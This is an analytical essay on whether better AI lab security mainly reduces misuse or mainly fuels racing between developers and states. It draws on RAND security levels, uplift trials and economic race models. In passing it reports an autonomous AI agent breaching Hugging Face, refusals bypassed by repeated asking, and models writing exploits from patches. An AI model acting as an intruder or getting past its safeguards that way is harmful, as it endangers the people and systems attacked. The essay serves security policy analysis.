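# Misuse or racing: how the case for more AI lab security depends on the danger it is meant to reduce

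## The dispute over securing AI labs, and the terms it needs

AI lab security means preventing the theft of models, and the research behind them, from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers guards at data centres, the software employees use to access models, the vetting of those employees, and checks on suppliers, including the makers of the air conditioners. Most people who worry about advanced AI want more of it. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national effort to bring American AI systems up to the highest security level defined by RAND, a US research organisation. The usual argument is that whoever steals a model can run it without its developer's restrictions.

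Peter Jordan, a software engineer, doubts that more security is clearly good. He explained why in *Hot Take*, a brief post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. When he wrote it, OpenAI's latest funding round had raised $40 billion. The sum puzzled him because, by his own argument, investors should not pay for something that thieves will take.

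Jordan's argument starts from two imaginary worlds. In one, anybody can easily steal any model that a developer trains. Training brings no profit or military advantage, so hardly anyone pays for it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) arrives only if a rich enough group thinks it would be good for everyone and funds it as philanthropy. In the other world, theft is impossible. The first company or country to reach AGI could dominate all the others, so everyone has a huge reason to invest and to hurry. The real world is somewhere in between. Jordan wrote that states could almost certainly steal from the three biggest developers, and that organised criminals or rival companies possibly could, while most private individuals could not. He inferred that each step towards security makes investment and racing more attractive, because it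 leaves fewer actors able to steal a model and compete with its developer.

Jordan could be right about the two extremes, but that inference could still fail for a particular measure between them. It is based only on the number of would-be thieves, and which ones a measure stops may matter a great deal. Suppose a developer shuts out every criminal gang but no foreign intelligence service. Terrorists lose a way to get the model, but a rival government can still copy it the week after launch, so the developer's own government has gained little over that rival. A measure aimed at spies might affect the contest between states much more.

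He also limited the argument in a postscript to *Hot Take*, saying that he had ignored misuse entirely to keep the post short, and that the case for marginal security is "much stronger" for anyone mainly worried about misuse. He qualified this slightly by adding that, in an obviously insecure world, companies may more easily see that people will misuse a dangerous capability, and may conclude that they should not create it. This qualification introduces a mechanism unrelated to profit or dominance. The mechanism is restraint, a developer's choice not to build, or to delay, a capability that it could build.

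### What a thief can take

Attackers mainly want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that weights deserve special protection because they condense everything that went into training: the computing power (a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra), the data and the improvements in method. Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to reproduce any of that, and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure it had before training. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

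The size of a model's weights helps the defender. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, fill terabytes of storage, so a copy takes time to move and a watchful security team has a chance of noticing. But customers expect to reach the model online at any hour, so the developer cannot simply keep it on machines with no network connection. Guarding copies of the weights achieves nothing for an open-weight model, because the developer publishes its weights for anyone to download.

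A thief may instead want algorithmic secrets, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, which RAND calls "algorithmic insights". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that these are harder to guard than model weights because they do not sit in one file. They are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of them away. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold a complete secret, but at the higher security levels this restricts how researchers ordinarily work. A terrorist group cannot do much with a better training method because it has no large cluster of chips to train on, whereas a rival developer has one and may benefit from the method for several generations of models. So a measure that protects only weights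 could reduce the risk of misuse a lot but the risk of a race rather little.

A developer can also take a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, it asks somebody else's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. US agencies said in September 2026 that six firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND lists distillation among 38 ways of attacking a developer. Storing the weights more securely does nothing to prevent it, but limiting how much each customer can ask might slow it down.

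### Who the thieves are

Criminals want something to sell, or a tool for further crimes. Terrorists want help in doing harm. Insiders, the developer's own employees, may act from a grudge or for money, and they are already past many of the defences. Rival companies want to catch up. States may want all the commercial value as well as military advantage. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* sets states apart from the other attackers, because protecting an AI project from a state is extremely difficult, while protecting it from ordinary criminals is difficult but not extraordinarily so.

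RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, turn this ordering into a scale. Each level corresponds to the most capable attack that a system can probably withstand, and includes all the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Who is behind them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who try every door at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attempts of moderate effort | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups with no special interest in this target |
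| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies, and top cyber nations that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public |

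The wording for SL5 follows *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how much priority the attacker gives the target. The same intelligence service could run a routine operation against one developer and a top-priority one against another, and only an SL5 system could plausibly stop both.

The scale rests more on judgement than on measurement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from AI companies, and asked how feasible each attack technique was for each kind of attacker. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs, criminals and insiders but much less about states, which is a problem for the dispute because SL4 and SL5 matter most to an argument about rival governments. The techniques range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, planted job applicants and armed break-ins. Some are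 cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 techniques are probably feasible only for states, which gives some idea of how much more work is needed to go beyond SL3.

### Misuse, racing and marginal security

Misuse is deliberate harm done with a model's help, such as a biological or cyber attack. For example, a terrorist group might buy a stolen model from a criminal and ask it for help with growing a pathogen. On the developer's service, a filter might have refused the request and a monitoring team might have noticed the customer. When the group runs the model on its own machines, nobody is monitoring it, and the group can remove any remaining refusals by modifying or retraining the model. Unlike a legitimate developer, a thief also has no reputation or licence to lose by enabling misuse. The *International AI Safety Report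 2026* (2026), an assessment for governments by an international group of experts, likens the risks of stolen weights to those of open-weight models, except that stolen weights may lack any of the mitigations.

Racing means that developers or states go faster and take less care because each fears that another will finish first. For example, two companies might each plan three months of safety tests before a launch. If each suspects that the other will cut its tests short, both may end up testing for only a month. Neither company wants this, but either one would risk falling behind if it alone kept to the full three months.

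Security affects racing by changing the value of winning, which is what a developer or state gains by coming first rather than second. *Hot Take* covers mostly the winner's side, and *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* adds the loser's. If the loser can steal the winner's weights, the winner stays ahead only briefly, and the loser does not spend long without AGI while its rival has it. Better security makes that theft harder, so coming first becomes better and coming second becomes worse, and both changes encourage haste. The post presents this as one plausible effect and expressly does not claim that better security is bad on balance.

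Marginal security means the next improvement on a developer's current security, as opposed to a choice between perfect security and none. An example is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights, which RAND lists among the measures for SL4. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second (both figures are only for illustration), a thief who has beaten every other defence still needs about 23 days to copy out the whole file. That gives the defenders three weeks to notice. The limit will stop an impatient or clumsy thief, but a patient one can still succeed.

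Real developers face this kind of choice. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below SL3, according to assessments described in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), and SL5 is not an immediate option for them. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that a developer's security level matters even when the best state hackers could still get in, and that security good enough to keep them out would greatly slow research, including safety research. Moving up one level may therefore be worthwhile when going all the way to SL5 is not, and the reverse is also possible.

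### What thieves are known to have taken

As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But intruders had broken into leading AI companies' systems, including Microsoft's email.

RAND, however, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. A Meta language model appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of a model said to be close to GPT-4. The two counts are compatible if a leak is not counted as a theft, but that distinction matters little to anyone worried about misuse, since strangers get the weights either way.

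Two cases in 2026 come close. In July, an intruder got into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and said that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the intrusion from start to finish. RAND's scale, which includes hobbyists and syndicates, has no obvious category for this kind of attacker.

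The second case did involve weights. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October that somebody was using its internal credentials. At first it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that in a 9 November update the company said the intruder had reached passwords and keys, datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts. (*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal, has "incomplete models".) On 24 October an intruder got in again, through a cloud provider that hosted some of the company's development machines. Investigators traced the first attack to a well-known criminal group seeking money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during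 October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

Fireworks is a hosting company, and incomplete weights from some of its customers fall far short of a finished frontier model. Still, criminals reached weights, and one of the break-ins went through a supplier. No confirmed theft from a frontier developer seems to have become public since the December 2025 count, and press coverage in December 2026 still treated such a theft as a future danger.

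That is somewhat reassuring about criminals, who tend to sell or boast about what they have stolen, but hardly reassuring about states. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders often stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. A state that had copied a frontier model would also have good reason to keep it secret. So nobody can estimate the probability of theft from a list of known cases.

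### Five questions about a proposed measure

Someone deciding whether to fund, require or carry out a security measure has to settle five things, preferably in this order.

1. How much misuse does the measure prevent? Jordan himself grants that the case for security is stronger here, so this is the place to start. The answer depends on which thieves the measure stops and on what they could have done with the model.
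2. What does it do to the value of winning? Jordan's argument needs the risk of theft to be large enough, and the measure effective enough, to change what developers or states expect to gain from coming first.
3. What does it do to leads and fear? Theft can bring a rival within weeks of the front, and a developer that feels a rival close behind may rush. Insecurity could then cause the very racing that Jordan blames on security.
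4. What happens between states? A government that can steal a rival's model may see less need to race for its own. It may also be tempted to break in and sabotage.
5. Does the measure weaken restraint? If some developers leave a dangerous capability unbuilt because they expect thieves to take it, better locks remove a reason to hold back. A developer that builds the model and only withholds it from release is showing a weaker form of restraint, since the weights then exist and somebody can steal them.

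## If the concern is misuse: estimating what a further security measure prevents

A security measure prevents misuse only if four things are true. Somebody who intends harm would otherwise have obtained the weights. They could have run them. The model would have let them do more harm than they could have done without it. And they had no other way to get an equally capable model at about the same time. A rough estimate multiplies the four together:

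*harm prevented = cut in the chance of theft × chance that the thief can run the model × extra harm per month of use × months until an equal model is available some other way*

If one factor is close to zero, so is the product, however good the security is. People also know much more about some factors than others. Several groups have measured the last factor, and a few experiments provide some evidence about the extra harm, but estimates of the chance of theft rest almost entirely on judgement.

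### The chance that someone dangerous gets the weights

Any estimate of how much misuse a further security measure prevents is a guess, because there has been no confirmed theft of a frontier model. The people to count are those who would use a stolen model to hurt others, such as terrorists, extortionists, the occasional employee with a grudge and perhaps a small, aggressive state. Security at SL3 or below on RAND's scale is meant to stop most of them, so moving a developer from SL2 to SL3 directly addresses this threat. Moving it from SL4 to SL5 mostly stops the best intelligence services, which have little reason to give terrorists a tool for making weapons.

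The thief may not be the person who misuses the model, though. A gang can sell its copy or post it online, where anyone can download it, as anyone could with the Meta model that leaked in 2023. A spy agency that guards stolen weights badly also adds a little to the risk of misuse.

Thieves also switch methods. Suppose a measure against remote hacking would cut the chance of theft from 10% to 4% if the hackers it stopped gave up. If half of them instead bribe an employee and succeed, the chance falls only to 7%. Estimates should use the chance of theft after attackers adapt, which is harder to guess and nearly always higher than if they gave up.

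### Whether a small group could run the model

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued in a comment thread there that a smaller actor who steals a model is not that dangerous at present, because dangerous uses would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, and that much is hard to buy secretly. He also said he was quite confused about how much such uses would cost.

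Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter, strongly disagreed. He believed that language models were already giving some help with weapons that favour the attacker, especially biological ones. He argued that getting this help takes a trivial amount of computing, even with a large model, because the attacker only has to extract the recipe. A weak state or a rich private group could do so during brief access to the model, and would not need the model after that.

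Helm-Burger seems to be right about the cost. In a 2025 laboratory trial that gave novices eight weeks of help from language models, the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens. At RAND's price of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, that comes to under seven dollars. The price assumes a machine that serves many customers at once. A thief would have to keep a whole machine running for a few conversations, so the real bill would be much larger, but it would not reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is among the largest that anyone can download. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, or about 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A terrorist cell would struggle to buy that many chips unnoticed, but a company with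 a plausible name could rent them.

Habryka's objection has more force against attacks that need a model to work for a long time, but even those are cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute priced one long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network, using 100 million tokens. It cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts at the highest price would cost $85,000, which a successful ransomware gang can afford. So for most dangerous uses, the second factor is probably closer to one than to zero. The exception is a thief who wants to train further models, which takes far more computing power.

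Apart from the argument about computing, Habryka thought the costs of biological risks were "vastly smaller" than the risk that AGI causes human extinction, and he gave them almost no weight. He thought some lesser disasters before AGI might be somewhat good because they could rally people to stop its development, although he was unsure about such indirect effects. Helm-Burger replied that the two risks are connected, because self-replicating weapons are the easiest way for anyone, including a hostile AI, to disempower humanity, and such an AI could pass a recipe to a terrorist group. Habryka accepted that biological weapons might be involved, but said that killing everybody would take extensive planning and deployment, which humans won't carry out because they don't want to die.

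Someone could accept every number in the misuse estimate and still agree with Habryka, because his reply is about how much weight the total should get relative to other dangers. The estimate is worth finishing if a pandemic that kills millions matters, but if only extinction matters, the case for more security depends on how it affects racing.

### What a model adds to a biological attack

Helm-Burger treats the recipe as the hard part, but the best experiment so far suggests that it isn't for beginners. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. The tasks together modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to use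 the internet without AI tools, and the other half to use the internet plus the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody received a protocol, and participants had to work out which reagents to pick from an inventory that included useless ones.

The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how healthy cells look and how to hold a pipette.

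This result doesn't rule out an effect, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with models grew cells successfully more often than those without (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and about six days sooner. They also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps at a higher rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warned against using their results as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer ones.

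The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the participants who used them were in much the same position as someone with stolen weights. But the control group had no AI. A real attacker who fails to steal the newest model can still use an older or open one, so stealing the newest one adds less than the trial's comparison suggests. Theft probably added very little for a novice in mid-2025.

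Results from tests done on a computer look very different. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a commentary by one of the trial's co-authors, published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet on computer-based tasks, and sometimes outperformed experts. A person can apparently get expert answers and still fail at lab work such as keeping cells alive.

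That makes skilled users the bigger worry. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. Someone with laboratory training can spot a wrong reagent, ask the right follow-up question and already has the practical skills. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) let experts test many more designs and let less experienced researchers operate specialised biological design tools. Trained people who want to cause mass death are rare, which lowers the chance of an attack, but each of them could do far more with a better model than a typical participant in the trial could.

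Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. For biology, then, the extra harm per month is probably small on average, with a small chance that it is enormous.

### What a model adds to a cyberattack

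The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, partly because testers can have the model carry out the whole attack. UK AISI said that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

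One such simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps across a network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institute ran it again in July with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. On a separate test with 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, they were able to execute arbitrary code in about 20 cases. The testers had switched off the safeguards that come with the public versions of these models, so they had roughly what a thief would have with stolen weights.

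The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones, since nobody defends them and an attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Tests on real software are stronger evidence. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, each of which reveals the flaw it fixes, and the model built eight working exploits by itself. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits when their safeguards were off, but they built fewer.

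A stolen frontier model would therefore help a criminal gang a good deal, probably from the first week. The worst plausible result is much less deadly than an engineered pandemic, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix software vulnerabilities before criminals exploit them. Defenders against a biological attack have no equally quick way to protect people.

### Other ways to get the same capability

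A thief's advantage ends when an equally capable open-weight model appears, because anyone can then use a model as good as the stolen one. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the average lag rises to six months.

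The true lag may be longer still. Epoch points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. But the post also notes that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may make the models look worse than they are. Epoch adds that closed developers don't always release their best models. A thief who copies a model months before its launch could stay ahead of open models for much longer than the published lag.

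Estimates of the lag in cyber capability are similar. UK AISI found in July 2026 that on narrow tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched those released just under seven months earlier. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model four months older on cyber tasks, but put it six months behind in overall capability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a cyber lag of six to seven months for the successor, GLM-5.3. These differences are too small, and the methods too varied, to say whether open models are catching up. UK AISI also warned against applying its cyber figures to other capabilities, so the lag in biology may differ.

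Open models can take longer to match one particular skill than their average lag suggests. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. If open models followed the old trend four to seven months behind, they would need 11 to 14 months to match it. Kimi K3's results in July fitted that forecast. UK AISI and CAISI found that it never gained full code execution on the 41 Chrome vulnerabilities, although it completed the whole simulated network attack once. By late October, however, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. The task differs from Anthropic's but is similar enough to suggest that 12 months was too long an estimate for this skill.

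Open-weight models' restrictions are easy to bypass. UK AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by asking again a few times. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Smaller models also make misuse cheaper. In *A year to fix security*, the blogger jyn estimates that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3 Flash around the clock. At one byte per parameter, its 320 billion parameters would fit on four or five 80-gigabyte chips, while Kimi K3 needs 35.

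Distillation, training a model on another model's answers, can shorten the lag. A terrorist group could hardly do this on a useful scale, but it could download the result if a large company did it and published the weights. The copy may be weak in some areas. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. This may be because a closed developer's service refuses most requests for exploits, so a copier collects few good answers to train on. Limiting bulk questioning and protecting the weights help each other, because making distillation harder may lengthen the lag, and a longer lag makes protecting the weights more useful.

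Other people don't need to steal the model because they already have access to it. A customer may trick it into helping, and an employee may misuse it on the company's own machines. The head of the company, or a government with legal authority over it, may use the model to gain power over others, and no protection against theft would stop them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they use the models most capable of exploits. Registration may deter some dangerous customers, but not a dishonest one who registers.

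The value of preventing theft also depends on how easily authorised people can misuse the model. If a patient customer can get round the safeguards in an afternoon, a stolen copy adds little except privacy. Preventing theft is worth much more if the safeguards hold, because theft is then one of the few ways to get the model's full help. Someone with money for only one measure should find out how well the safeguards work before spending it on theft protection.

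### Working out an example

Suppose criminals and terrorists have a 10% chance of stealing a new model on the day it is finished, and a measure would cut this to 4%, after allowing for thieves who switch methods. Suppose also that an equally capable open-weight model will appear four months later. The measure then shortens the expected period of unrestricted access before that release from 0.4 months (10% of four months) to 0.16 months, a reduction of 0.24 months, or about a week.

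If the lag is 12 months, the same measure saves 6% of 12 months, which is 0.72 months, or about three weeks. The security and the attackers are the same as before, but the benefit is three times as large because each prevented theft would have given the thief three times as long with a model that nobody else could download.

Thieves rarely succeed on the day a model is finished, and the lag matters even more when the theft comes later. The table shows the expected months saved if the theft would have happened as soon as the model was finished, or three months later.

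| Open-weight lag | Theft on the first day | Theft after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 7 months | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 12 months | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The late thief has one month before the advantage disappears if the lag is four months, and nine months if the lag is 12. Tripling the lag therefore increases the benefit ninefold.

The figures in the table are months of access, and harm also depends on the remaining two factors. If there is an even chance that the thief can run the model, every figure halves. Someone then has to estimate the extra harm per month by judging who the likely thieves are and what they want. A ransomware gang might do steady damage each month, so the figures would translate fairly directly into money. The extra harm from a biological attack is nearly always zero and very occasionally catastrophic, so a monthly average is a poor guide to it.

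### When a short lag still matters

The calculation treats every month as equally dangerous. In cyber security the first months are much more dangerous, because defenders are still fixing the vulnerabilities that a new model can find. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, got early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A thief with the same model in March might have found many of those bugs unfixed.

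Suppose, for illustration, that defenders halve the remaining danger every month. If a thief's first month of access does one unit of harm, four months of access do 1.875 units and 12 months do almost exactly two. Because most of the harm comes early, a measure that prevents theft is worth almost as much with a short lag as with a long one. Such a measure is worth most during the weeks before and just after release, when a developer might reasonably accept slower work in exchange for tighter controls.

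Real defenders are slower than this in one respect, because users take time to install a fix after it is released. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, largely to protect people who are slow to update. During those months, an attacker who can turn a patch into an exploit can still target the many people who haven't installed it.

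In biology, a short lag matters for a different reason. If Helm-Burger is right that the attacker only needs to extract a recipe, a week with the model may do as much harm as a year. The harm then depends on whether a dangerous person gets access at all. The measure in the example would cut the chance of such access by six percentage points, whatever the lag. But an attacker whom it stops can try again with an open-weight model four months later, so the measure may only postpone the attack. Postponement helps if the police find the attacker in the meantime, or if companies that make DNA to order get better at screening their customers, but four months is not long for either.

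The wait could become much longer if the makers of open-weight models stopped publishing the dangerous ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. That delay barely changes the estimate. But if Z.ai and every comparable company refused to publish such models at all, theft would be one of the few remaining ways to get one, and the misuse case for guarding closed weights would be far stronger than any figure in the table indicates.

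## If the concern is racing: whether the risk of theft makes winning worth less

A terrorist may need to use a stolen model only once, while a rival developer or government wants to catch up. How likely the rival is to do so by theft affects how hard everyone tries to finish first.

Suppose one developer reaches AGI a year before its rival. If theft is impossible, it has AGI to itself for 12 months. If the rival has an even chance of copying the weights after two months, the winner can expect seven months alone (half of 12 plus half of two). Winning is then worth less, and losing does less harm because the loser expects a shorter wait. If a security measure cuts the rival's chance of theft to 25%, the winner's expected time alone rises to nine and a half months, over a third longer. The loser's expected wait grows by the same amount, so both developers have more reason to hurry.

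How much more winning is worth depends on the value of the extra months to the winner. A company that earns a steady profit from having the best model gains two and a half months of profit. A state that needs nine uninterrupted months to turn AGI into lasting military superiority may gain far more, because its chance of getting them rises from 50% to 75%.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would have enough time to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. They argue that this may take a gap of many capability levels rather than one. States can steal models at current levels of security, and developers are unlikely to prevent this soon. A rival that falls behind could therefore catch up by stealing the weights, if it is skilled enough to use and improve them.

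They express the consequences as payoffs for two actors who each choose whether to race. After their changes, one actor's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Actor does not race | 3 | 0 |
| Actor races | 3 (originally 4) | 1 (originally 2) |

Only the order of the numbers matters. With the original 4, racing was the better choice whatever the rival did, but with a 3, an actor gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. (The drop from 2 to 1 reflects the dangers of a race between two hasty actors.) Theft is only one of their reasons for lowering the 4. Others are sabotage and the diminishing returns to computing power, so better security might not restore the 4. If it did, racing would again be the better choice whatever the rival did, which is the simplest form of Jordan's worry.

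They leave the payoff of 0 unchanged, although the same argument applies to it. An actor that stays out while its rival races could steal the result, so its payoff should be higher than if theft were impossible. If that payoff rose above 1, racing would never be the better choice, and the sensible plan would be to wait and steal. But an actor that stays out completely may not have the chips or engineers to use what it steals.

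### A model of the race

Payoffs that only rank the outcomes can't show how much a smaller prize would slow developers down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that can, under its assumptions. In the model, developers race through a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

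Each developer chooses what share of its chips to use for research that makes its models more capable. It always uses 5% for safety research and leaves the rest for customers. A larger research share gets it to the finish sooner, but safety knowledge then has less time to build up, so a catastrophe is usually more likely. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out what all of them hope to gain. Developer *n* wants to maximise

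*Uₙ = exp(−(H(x₁) + … + H(x_N))/N) × exp(−r·T(xₙ)) × (B + Π·pₙ)*

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens. *H(x)* is the total danger over the whole period if a developer uses the share *x* for research, and each of the *N* developers contributes one *N*th of it. The second factor reduces the reward with each month of waiting, and *T(x)* is the finishing date. In the last bracket, *B* is what the company is worth at the end whether or not it wins, *Π* (capital pi) is the extra prize for commercial leadership, and *pₙ* is the chance of winning that prize.

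That chance depends on when each developer finishes. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where *κ* (kappa) is the decisiveness of the race. At Gan's value of 0.075, a month improves the odds by about 8% and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A developer who finishes a year before two rivals who finish together has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three finish at the same time. Finishing first helps but doesn't guarantee the prize, because customers may still prefer a later model.

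Now consider a developer deciding whether to slow down by one more month when everyone is level. Let *V* be the reduction in total danger if all developers did so. Its own delay achieves only *V/N*. The delay costs it *r*, because the reward comes a month later, plus *κ(N − 1)π/N* in worse odds of winning. It stops slowing down when the benefit equals the cost. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing condition:

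*V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three developers |
|---|---|---|
| V | Reduction in accumulated danger from one more month of delay | 8.3% at the racing pace |
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate | 0.25% |
| κ | Decisiveness | 0.075 per month |
| π | The prize as a share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |

On the right-hand side, *Nr* is 0.75% and the part due to the prize is 7.5%. A racing developer therefore refuses another month of delay unless it removes at least 8.3% of danger (measured as accumulated hazard, which differs slightly from percentage points of probability). If a common rule slows everyone together, no developer's odds of winning change and the industry counts the whole danger. The condition is then just *V = r*, so another month of delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.25% of danger.

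Open source in its ideal form also leads to *V = r*. Gan means something stronger than open weights, where every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. No developer can then get ahead, which removes the contest for the prize. Each developer's research also moves the frontier that all of them share, so each bears the full danger it adds. Developers therefore slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it.

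| Situation | Share of chips used for research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, with decisiveness halved | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| The same, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or ideal open source | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row contains only inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while Gan assumed the 50% and set the decisiveness to produce it. The other rows show what follows in that scenario and aren't forecasts. This is a working paper by a single economist, and its results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the coordinated pace reduces it to 3.8%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, impatience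 and disregard for the danger to others would be enough to make developers use more than half of their chips for research. Someone who puts the danger at 10% therefore shouldn't expect a smaller prize to bring that share below half.

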